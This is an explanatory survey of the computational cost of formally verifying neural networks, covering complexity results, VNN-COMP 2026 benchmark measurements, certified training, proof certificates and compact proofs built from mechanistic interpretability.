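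In the worst case, however, branch and bound still has to go through all 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues designed the verifier in *Reluplex* to put off splitting for as long as possible. While it searches for a bad input, it allows a unit's total and output to be temporarily inconsistent, and it repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. In the paper's example, a two-unit network computes the absolute value of its input, and the verifier must find an input between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 0.5. Every value starts at 0. The verifier raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. It then raises that unit's total to match, which sets the input to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, and the verifier did not need to split.

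On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to decide all the others. Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, took 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simpler queries. It answered three within about a second each, but they found from its logs that whenever it had to split, it ran out of time after four hours.

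Newer verifiers process many cases at once. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bound propagation and branch and bound with cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that tighten a relaxation. It builds the on/off conditions into the bounds, so it does not need a separate linear program for each case, and a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of cases together. This helps greatly in practice, but in the worst case each undecided unit still doubles the number of cases, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time.

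### A logic puzzle inside a network

There is strong evidence that no cleverer method can avoid exponential growth altogether. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

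In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a bad input, where linear conditions define the domain and the bad outputs. Their argument translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of the three is true. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with three clauses and four variables, here called A, B, C and D:

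(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To negate x, it computes 1 − x. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit in the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − s),

where s is the sum of the clause's three values. The result is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the results for all the clauses, so it equals 3 only if all three are satisfied. When B and C are true and the others false, the output is 3. When all four variables are false, the first clause fails and the output is 2. Asking whether the output can be 3 is thus the same as asking whether the formula can be satisfied.

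But inputs to a network can be fractions. If every input is 0.5, each clause has a sum of 1.5 and counts as satisfied, even in a formula that no choice of true and false can satisfy. Katz and colleagues added two units for each input x to compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

with a very small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. They intended this to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes. At x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are 0. Their replacement is |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1 and which also takes two ReLU units. Katz and colleagues had repaired the construction in a different way in a later version of their paper.

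The original argument had another gap. To show that the question belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the bad input as the certificate, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no reason why a bad input with a short description must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of which units are on. Once those states are fixed, finding the input is a linear program, and a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of limited length if it has any solution.

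They then show that much simpler networks are already hard to verify. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough:

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where the first sum covers the n variables and the second covers the m clauses. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause is satisfied. So "y is always less than n/2" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. The example formula needs just 11 ReLU units, two for each variable and one for each clause. Restricting the weights does not help either. The question remains NP-complete when every weight and constant in the network is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

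These results concern finding a violation, while deciding whether φ holds for every input in D is coNP-complete. A single bad input is a short proof that φ fails, but if φ holds, there may be no short proof of it unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The large proof certificates that Marabou produced for the ACAS Xu networks are consistent with this.

NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time. Gokavarapu and colleagues state that for some families of networks any complete verifier must take exponential time in the number of ReLU units. A proof of their claim would also show that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, which is still an open question.

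### Narrow networks that run repeatedly

Verification can be hard even when a network's layers are narrow. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer, provided that the number of layers can grow. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, and its complexity with two is unknown.

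Their main results are about a network that runs repeatedly on its own output, as happens when a controller acts, changes its surroundings and acts again. They ask whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a bad region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of runs, T:

| Limit on the number of runs | Difficulty of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| T, counted as part of the problem's size | NP-complete |
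| T, written as an ordinary number | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

The first two rows differ because the limit T can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it. A limit of a billion, for example, has ten digits. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking an answer can take exponential time. NEXP-complete questions have been proved to have no polynomial-time method, so this result doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

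The proof builds a network that simulates any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To store a tape of 0s and 1s in one number, Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for 0 and the digit 3 for 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. A ReLU network's output cannot jump from one value to another, so the gap between these ranges gives it room to change gradually. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's position, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape. A third is working space.

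The remaining number is a flag for invalid input. Most numbers in a box of starting points do not represent any tape, and the network might reach the bad region from one of them by accident. If the machine reads a digit other than 1 or 3, the flag becomes positive and stays positive. The bad region includes only points where the flag is zero, so the network cannot reach it once the flag is positive.

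All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number by 4, so a rounding error grows to about 4ᵏ times its original size after k shifts. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for only 12 symbols of tape. A real computer that stores four such numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states. The question is then decidable in principle, because one could check every state, but checking that many is impractical.

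When the number of inputs is fixed at four, the computation needed for verification grows with depth, or with the number of runs, and not with width, as Bournez and colleagues conclude. Their conclusion does not hold in general, because Sälzer and Lange's hard networks have one hidden layer and become wider as the number of inputs grows.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, such as the words of a text, and uses attention to move information between positions in the sequence. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with unique hard attention, where each position in an attention layer copies information only from the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. Most language models instead take a weighted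 average of information from many positions.

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers that answer yes or no, and show that deciding whether any input gets a "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete. If "yes" meant that a filter lets a harmful message through, a proof that no such input exists would be an alignment proof for the filter. Deciding whether two transformers always give the same answer is also EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with an exponential amount of memory. Like NEXP-complete questions, EXPSPACE-complete questions provably have no polynomial-time method, and under standard assumptions they take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

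The difficulty comes from counting. Suppose a transformer should accept only sequences that begin

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # …

and continue to 1111, with a letter after each binary number. At each # sign, one attention step finds the previous # sign, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by one. A transformer that handles four-digit numbers in this way accepts nothing shorter than 16 blocks. With N digits it needs 2ᴺ blocks, although the transformer itself grows only polynomially with N.

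Bergsträßer and colleagues then place many such rows one after another. An attention step can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the block in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore check that each row follows from the one before, as in a record of a computer's memory at successive moments. If that computer counts through every value of a memory with 2ᴺ bits, the shortest input the transformer accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ rows. For N = 8 that is about 10⁷⁷ rows, so testing would never find that input.

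This argument requires inputs of unlimited length, but real language models have a maximum. If the specification covers only inputs of up to K symbols, and K counts towards the size of the problem, a bad input is a certificate that a computer can check by running the transformer on it. Finding a violation is then in NP, which is still hard but far less hard than when length is unlimited.

The complexity of verification also depends on the form of attention. The construction relies on finding the most recent match. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the complexity drops to NEXP if every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost. For ordinary averaging attention, they cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable when numbers may have any finite precision and the transformer receives no information about position beyond the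 order of the symbols. The assumption about precision also fails for real models, which store every number in a fixed number of bits.

### Large networks that are easy to verify

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the hardness result means that every polynomial-time method fails on some networks and specifications. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is limited, and the same reasoning applies when the network can have any number of units but only a limited number are undecided. For example, a network with a million units, ten of them undecided over the domain, has at most 1,024 cases to check.

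The difficulty can also depend on the specification. In the one-layer network built from a 3-SAT formula, proving that y is always less than n/2 is as hard as showing that the formula has no solution, but proving that y is never more than n/2 is easy. Each |xᵢ − ½| comes from two ReLU units with totals between −½ and ½, and the linear upper bounds on their outputs add up to exactly ½. A linear relaxation therefore proves the claim for every formula without splitting.

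The ACAS Xu networks vary in a similar way, although they are all the same size. The verifier in *Reluplex* settled property 3 but timed out on property 7, which requires that one of the networks never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to the large domain and the particular network.

Developers can use this variation to design networks that are easier to verify. If every unit is decided over a domain, the network is a linear function there, and one linear program is enough to prove or disprove the property. A network that was linear over a large domain would be too simple to be useful, but a robustness proof covers only a small box around one picture. Units can be decided within each box and still change state from one picture to another.

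For networks that run repeatedly, Bournez and colleagues suggest preventing the network from magnifying small differences, since their hard examples need to multiply by 4 at every shift. They believe, but have not proved, that questions with a limited number of runs would then be easier than NEXP-complete. They add that their worst-case results do not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. For transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for designs that cannot hold large counters. They describe the evidence on whether transformers can learn these compact solutions as mixed, so it is unclear whether training ever produces such counters.

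## Measured verification costs on current neural networks

The worst case is a poor guide to how long a particular proof will take, so researchers measure it. The broadest measurements come from VNN-COMP, the yearly contest that supplied several of the specifications described earlier. For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most entrants chose one with a 24-gigabyte A10G graphics processor (GPU).

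An instance in the competition is one network, one specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, usually with a total limit of about six hours. ACAS Xu instances had a limit of 116 seconds each, and safeNLP instances had 20 seconds. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, scored 10 points, with no bonus for speed. An unanswered instance scored zero. A wrong answer lost 150 points, so guessing raised a verifier's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 15 times out of 16.

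The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

Proofs were much harder to get than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without case splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The gap in proofs between SuperSimple and the winner somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the makers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that simple bounds could prove. Because of that kind of selection, the 94% is also not an estimate for networks in general.

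Verifiers have improved greatly on the older problems. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 instances, including property 7, on which the verifier in *Reluplex* had timed out. α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds per instance.

Two verifiers also settled all 1,080 safeNLP claims, of which only 418 were true. The other 662 were false because some point in the box received the wrong label, even though developers had trained the networks to be robust on such boxes. That point may not correspond to any real sentence.

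### Large networks and hard networks

The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it within time limits that averaged 20 minutes per claim.

Each claim concerns one picture, made of 150,528 numbers. Some claims allow all of these numbers to change, while others allow only a single pixel to change. Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the permitted changes are. In a network like VGG16, each unit in the early layers receives input from only a small patch of the picture. If one pixel changes, every early unit whose patch excludes it keeps the same total and is therefore decided. So a claim about a very large network can involve few undecided units.

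The two small transformers in the competition were harder to verify, although they have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG16. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims about them within 100 seconds each. One reason is that attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and a verifier must bound these products as well as the nonlinear activation functions. The comparison is not quite fair because the transformer benchmark excludes pictures that simple bounds could easily handle.

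Other benchmarks confirm that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Several verifiers settled every instance in a benchmark whose networks have only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign recognition networks that have at most 1.8 million parameters and round their internal values to +1 or −1. No verifier proved any of its 45 claims; α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and left the rest open.

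The Relusplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of undecided units. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. For example, suppose a unit's total z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is then always on and outputs z. The expression

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its units are undecided. The function, the domain and the specification are unchanged, yet a verifier that splits on units now has more cases to consider. The makers gave the rewritten instances three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all of the benchmark's 120 instances, while PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94.

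### Training a network to be easy to verify

Developers can also reduce the computation a proof needs by changing how they train the network. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on an example. Robustness depends on the highest loss anywhere in the box around the example, but computing that exactly is as hard as verification, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it instead.

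Suppose a network scores a picture 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and interval bounds show that anywhere in the box "cat" scores at least 1.5 and "dog" at most 2. These bounds don't rule out "dog" winning by 0.5. Certified training adjusts the weights until the lower bound for "cat" exceeds the upper bound for "dog". This makes the network more robust and also easier to verify, because the training favors tight bounds.

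Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the leading methods. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α L_ver + (1 − α) L_adv,

where L_ver is the upper bound from interval propagation, L_adv is the highest loss that a search for bad inputs finds, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The true worst loss lies between the two. Interval bounds currently give the best results in training, although they are looser than CROWN's.

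Kaulen and colleagues say that accuracy on unaltered pictures is generally far worse with this training than with ordinary training. Accuracy falls further as the radius grows. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, the one for δ = 8/255 is 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the one for 2/255.

Researchers have usually compared methods at one chosen balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best settings across the whole range, and often improved on the published ones. They conclude that recent methods have improved less on older ones than their developers claimed, especially at large radii. No method was best everywhere. MTL-IBP tended to give stronger guarantees, while SABR did better where ordinary accuracy was high. SABR computes interval bounds over only a small part of the box, so its training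 loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final guarantee is still sound, because a verifier checks the whole box after training.

### Does a wider network take longer to verify?

For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen also contributed a test of how network width affects verification. He trained six networks with MTL-IBP, three of standard width and three wider, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds, and these took more than 830 hours of computing in total.

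| Pictures and δ | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius but made no real difference at the larger one, so size alone does not determine how long verification takes.

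The larger radius caused fewer timeouts, even though a larger box widens the range of every unit's total in a fixed network and so leaves more units undecided. Kaulen trained a separate network for each radius. Training for 8/255 has to keep the bounds tight over a much larger box, which probably leaves fewer undecided units that matter. A larger box also contains more bad inputs, and a check ends as soon as the verifier finds one.

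The accuracy figures support the second explanation. At 8/255, the standard network labels 21.7% of the pictures correctly but isn't proved robust on them. Only 1.34% of all pictures timed out, so α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for nearly all of that 21.7%. For the wider network at 2/255, the corresponding share is 25.1%, and more than half of those pictures timed out. Nobody reported the number of undecided units, so the first explanation remains a guess.

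Timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is better. At 2/255, the wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, against 66.04% for the standard one. If every picture that timed out were robust, the wider network would lead, with 74.61% against 72.62%.

### Wrong answers and certificates

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers marked as incorrect:

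| Verifier | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The error count includes both wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so the 955 errors are not all false proofs. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors.

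The count can also include false proofs. The organisers can check a counterexample themselves, but they accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples many inputs and infers that a property holds. Its developer calls these answers unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next-best verifier claimed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may be right about all 200, but the benchmark's makers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

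Two benchmarks address this problem. One encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, so the right answers are known in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The single error by α,β-CROWN was on SoundnessBench.

A certificate for each proof would remove the need to rely on other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that checking the trees of cases discussed earlier requires no division, which keeps rounding errors smaller. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion on a branch, the check fails on that branch and the user gets a warning.

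Certificate size is the main obstacle, even for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. Across several benchmarks, the best trimming method that Isac and colleagues tested made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it increased verification time by 7% to 20%. A proof needs all of its final cases, so trimming cannot remove them, and certificates still grow with the number of cases.

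A possible remedy is to prove the property for a smaller network that allows every output of the original, and to add a certificate that it does. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) develops this idea as work in progress, because a smaller network is expected to have a shorter proof.

*Certified but Private* (2026) reports costs for a different kind of certificate, which lets a checker confirm that CROWN's bounds hold without seeing the network's weights. For a digit classifier with two layers of 20 ReLU units, a 3-megabyte certificate took 23 seconds to produce and one second to check. Adding a third layer roughly doubled these figures. CROWN computed the bounds in about 0.00013 seconds, so anyone with the weights would do better to rerun it. The certificates are useful when the owner keeps the weights secret, and they cover only bounds that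 CROWN can prove without case splitting.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and linear bound propagation adds large working matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways to split this memory load between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the working matrices. For a network with that layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, this method required looser interval bounds.

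The alternative, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. Each GPU collects the missing weights from the other just before computing a layer and deletes them afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

More GPUs bring diminishing returns with this method. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's simplified model, a network with d layers of width h and C working matrices needs (d + C)h² numbers on one GPU and

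(d/P + 1 + C)h²

on each of P GPUs. With eight layers and two working matrices, the requirement falls from 10h² to 7h² on two GPUs and 4h² on eight, but it can never fall below 3h². The savings they measured were larger than the model predicts.

The method does not save time by itself, since each GPU still does the full calculation for every layer and must also wait for weights to arrive. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced an apparent 27-fold advantage in an early experiment to a setting that gave the two set-ups different amounts of work. Tensor parallelism does divide the arithmetic among the GPUs, but it adds communication between them.

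Vorobyov and Ilyushin also combined the sharded method with branch and bound and completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 image classifier with 19 convolutional layers. The adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each unit took up most of the memory, and neither method was designed to reduce that storage.

A verifier could instead give different cases to different GPUs. Two GPUs would at best halve the time, and in the worst case one more undecided unit would double it again.

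### Guarantees from random samples

Some methods avoid case splitting by accepting a small chance of error. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. A theorem then limits how far the picture must move before this majority can change. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies receives the winning label, with p above one half, the label is constant within a distance of

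R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The value of p has to be estimated from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the label "cat", one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.8. R is a straight-line distance over all the numbers in the picture, so an R of 0.8 allows every number to change by three brightness steps out of 255 in a picture with 3,072 numbers, but by less than one step in a picture with 150,528.

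The method runs the network 10,000 times for each picture, so the total computation grows only in proportion to that of one run, however many units are undecided. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. Noise strong enough to give a large radius also makes pictures harder to recognise.

Two entrants in the competition, NNV and n2v, offer another probabilistic method, conformal prediction. It uses sampled inputs to set limits that will hold, with a stated probability, for a new input drawn in the same way. According to NNV's developers, this method scales better to large networks. It gives much less protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

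### The distance to a language model

The number of parameters is only one influence on how long a proof takes, and often not the main one. α,β-CROWN proved claims about VGG16 within an average limit of 20 minutes. Many large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a model with 100 billion has about 700 times as many as VGG16. Multiplying 20 minutes by 700 gives a misleading estimate of ten days for a proof about such a model on the same hardware, assuming enough memory.

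The number of inputs a claim covers can affect the computation needed to prove it far more than the model's size does. If three words in a prompt can each be replaced by any of ten synonyms, there are 1,000 possible prompts, and running the model on all of them proves a claim about its next word. The computation this takes grows in proportion to the model's size. If thirty words can vary in the same way, there are 10³⁰ prompts, too many to run through even a small model. A claim about every prompt of 1,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads, would cover 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts if the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens.

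The proofs about VGG16 cover small changes to each of 18 pictures. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a proof that its next token stays the same when the numbers representing one prompt change slightly. People trying to get harmful answers usually rewrite the whole prompt, which can change those numbers much more.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network. Language models are transformers, and the competition's transformers were harder to verify than VGG16 even at a tiny fraction of its size. A language model also runs once for every token of its answer, taking its own earlier output as input. A claim about a whole answer therefore covers hundreds or thousands of runs in sequence, while each image benchmark covers only one.

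## Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

The verifiers discussed so far use a network's weights, but no explanation of what the network has learned to do. Such an explanation can shorten a proof. For example, if the order of four numbers does not affect a network's answer, checking one order covers all 24. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method for writing "compact proofs". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to infer a trained network's algorithm from its weights.

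Their theorems have the form:

the accuracy of f over D is at least b.

This is weaker than a claim about every x in D. A network with a proved accuracy of 95% may fail on one input in twenty, and an attacker could look for those inputs.

A compact proof combines a general argument that a certain program never overestimates any network's accuracy with a record of running that program on one network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the computation the program needs. They measure its tightness by dividing the proven lower bound b by the true accuracy. A proof that accuracy is at least zero needs no computation and has a tightness of zero. Running the network on every input gives a tightness of 1, but it is the longest proof anyone would consider.

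### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer and no ReLU units. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could check them all, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then tried 102 proof strategies on every network.

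The networks all solve the task in much the same way. They give each number in the sequence a share of attention that rises by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number rises by one. The output then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so the largest number dominates. The order of the numbers has little effect. The last number also influences the output through a direct path that bypasses attention, but this effect is small too.

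One of the strategies works as follows. Take the sequence 10, 45, 62, 30. The network scores all 64 possible answers, and it is correct if 62 scores highest. To compare 62 with one wrong answer, say 45, let g(n) be the attention weight of the number n multiplied by how strongly n favours 45 over 62, with the direct path included. Leaving order aside, the network prefers 62 exactly when

g(10) + g(45) + g(62) + g(30) < 0.

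Now consider two simpler sequences, 10, 10, 62, 30 and 45, 45, 62, 30. For these, the sums are

2g(10) + g(62) + g(30) and 2g(45) + g(62) + g(30).

The sum for the original sequence is the average of these two sums. If both are negative, the original sum is negative too. The same reasoning applies to every other wrong answer, so a network that is correct on both simpler sequences must also be correct on the original. Order changes the terms slightly, so the proof assumes the least favourable order.

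The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible repeat counts. The program computes tables of attention and copying strengths once and reuses them for each check. It counts a full sequence as correct only if all the related simple sequences pass.

This takes about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations (34 million), while brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion). The average proved accuracy is 95.3%, which is below the true accuracy because the network gets some sequences right even though a related simple sequence fails in its least favourable order.

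The saving grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues reused the strategy on 604 more networks, including some for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers:

| Numbers in the sequence | Operations, brute force | Operations, compact proof | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

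For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The compact proof took less than two minutes, but its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. With ten numbers per sequence, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 made the proof eight times as long and lowered the average proved accuracy to 88.2%.

### Small errors with no pattern

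Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention to a number rises with its size. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst member each time. This cut the computation by another factor of 16, to 2²¹ operations, but the average proved accuracy fell sharply, to 70.2%.

To go further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid computing the full table of attention scores, which is the product of four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, the table's strongest pattern is about 500 times as strong as the next. In this pattern, the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention. Because the table is so simple, a shorter proof can use the main patterns and put a limit on the rest.

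The remainder is harmless because it changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, whereas raising a number by one raises its score by about 7. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was supposed to avoid. Without that step, one has to assume that the small errors in the four matrices combine in the worst possible way, and the best limit Gross and colleagues found was 5.67. A quicker method, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gave a limit of 97.

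An error of 97 would be enough to make the network attend more to 49 than to 62. The quicker method lowered the proved accuracy for the same network from 63.5% to 29.3%. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. Compact proofs are therefore also a way to test explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them. If an explanation of a network leads only to a loose bound, the explanation is probably incomplete.

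### Larger and different networks

The networks in that first study had no ReLU units, which most networks need. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with 512 of them. The transformer adds two numbers and wraps around at 59, as a clock does at 12. The researchers found that each unit contributes roughly the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer's total approximates the whole area, which has an exact formula. The widths of the rectangles limit how wrong the approximation can be. The researchers used this limit to compute a useful bound on the layer's error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without running the layer on each pair. The computation takes time proportional to the number of weights.

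In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. They first built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, its score for the correct answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. They then calculated a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the explanation is wrong, the difference is large and the bound is poor, but the proof is still valid. The method ran three times as fast as brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful bound.

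In all of this work, people had to write the proof strategy by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this step and tests parts of the idea on small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first with a single list of features. The proof moves through the layers one at a time:

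error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in every layer, an error in the first of ten layers could grow by a factor of 3⁹, or 19,683, before the output.

The resulting bounds are useful for a single layer of ReLU-type units but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same unit at once. The researchers penalised this during the crosscoder's training, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80% but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. The trade-off was similar for models across a thousandfold range of sizes, which is encouraging, but this result concerns only one source of error and is not a proof about a larger model.

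*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead applies ordinary verifiers to the explanation. On image-recognition networks, its algorithms search for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, and prove that the circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a region. The proof relies on a verifier, so the method has the same limits on network size as other verification.

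### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case ones might deal with structureless errors. Suppose a calculation has 100 leftover errors, each either +1 or −1. Their total could be as large as 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it establishes something about the signs. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 10. A heuristic explanation assumes the signs are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

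The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has made such estimates its main research programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher, sets out the approach. ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. One example in the post is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. If 530 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, ordinary sampling puts the share at 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the share is half and that the numbers are unrelated to one another, then corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, so it stays almost exactly at 50%. Nobody has proved that the numbers are unrelated in this sense, so the result is an estimate rather than a theorem.

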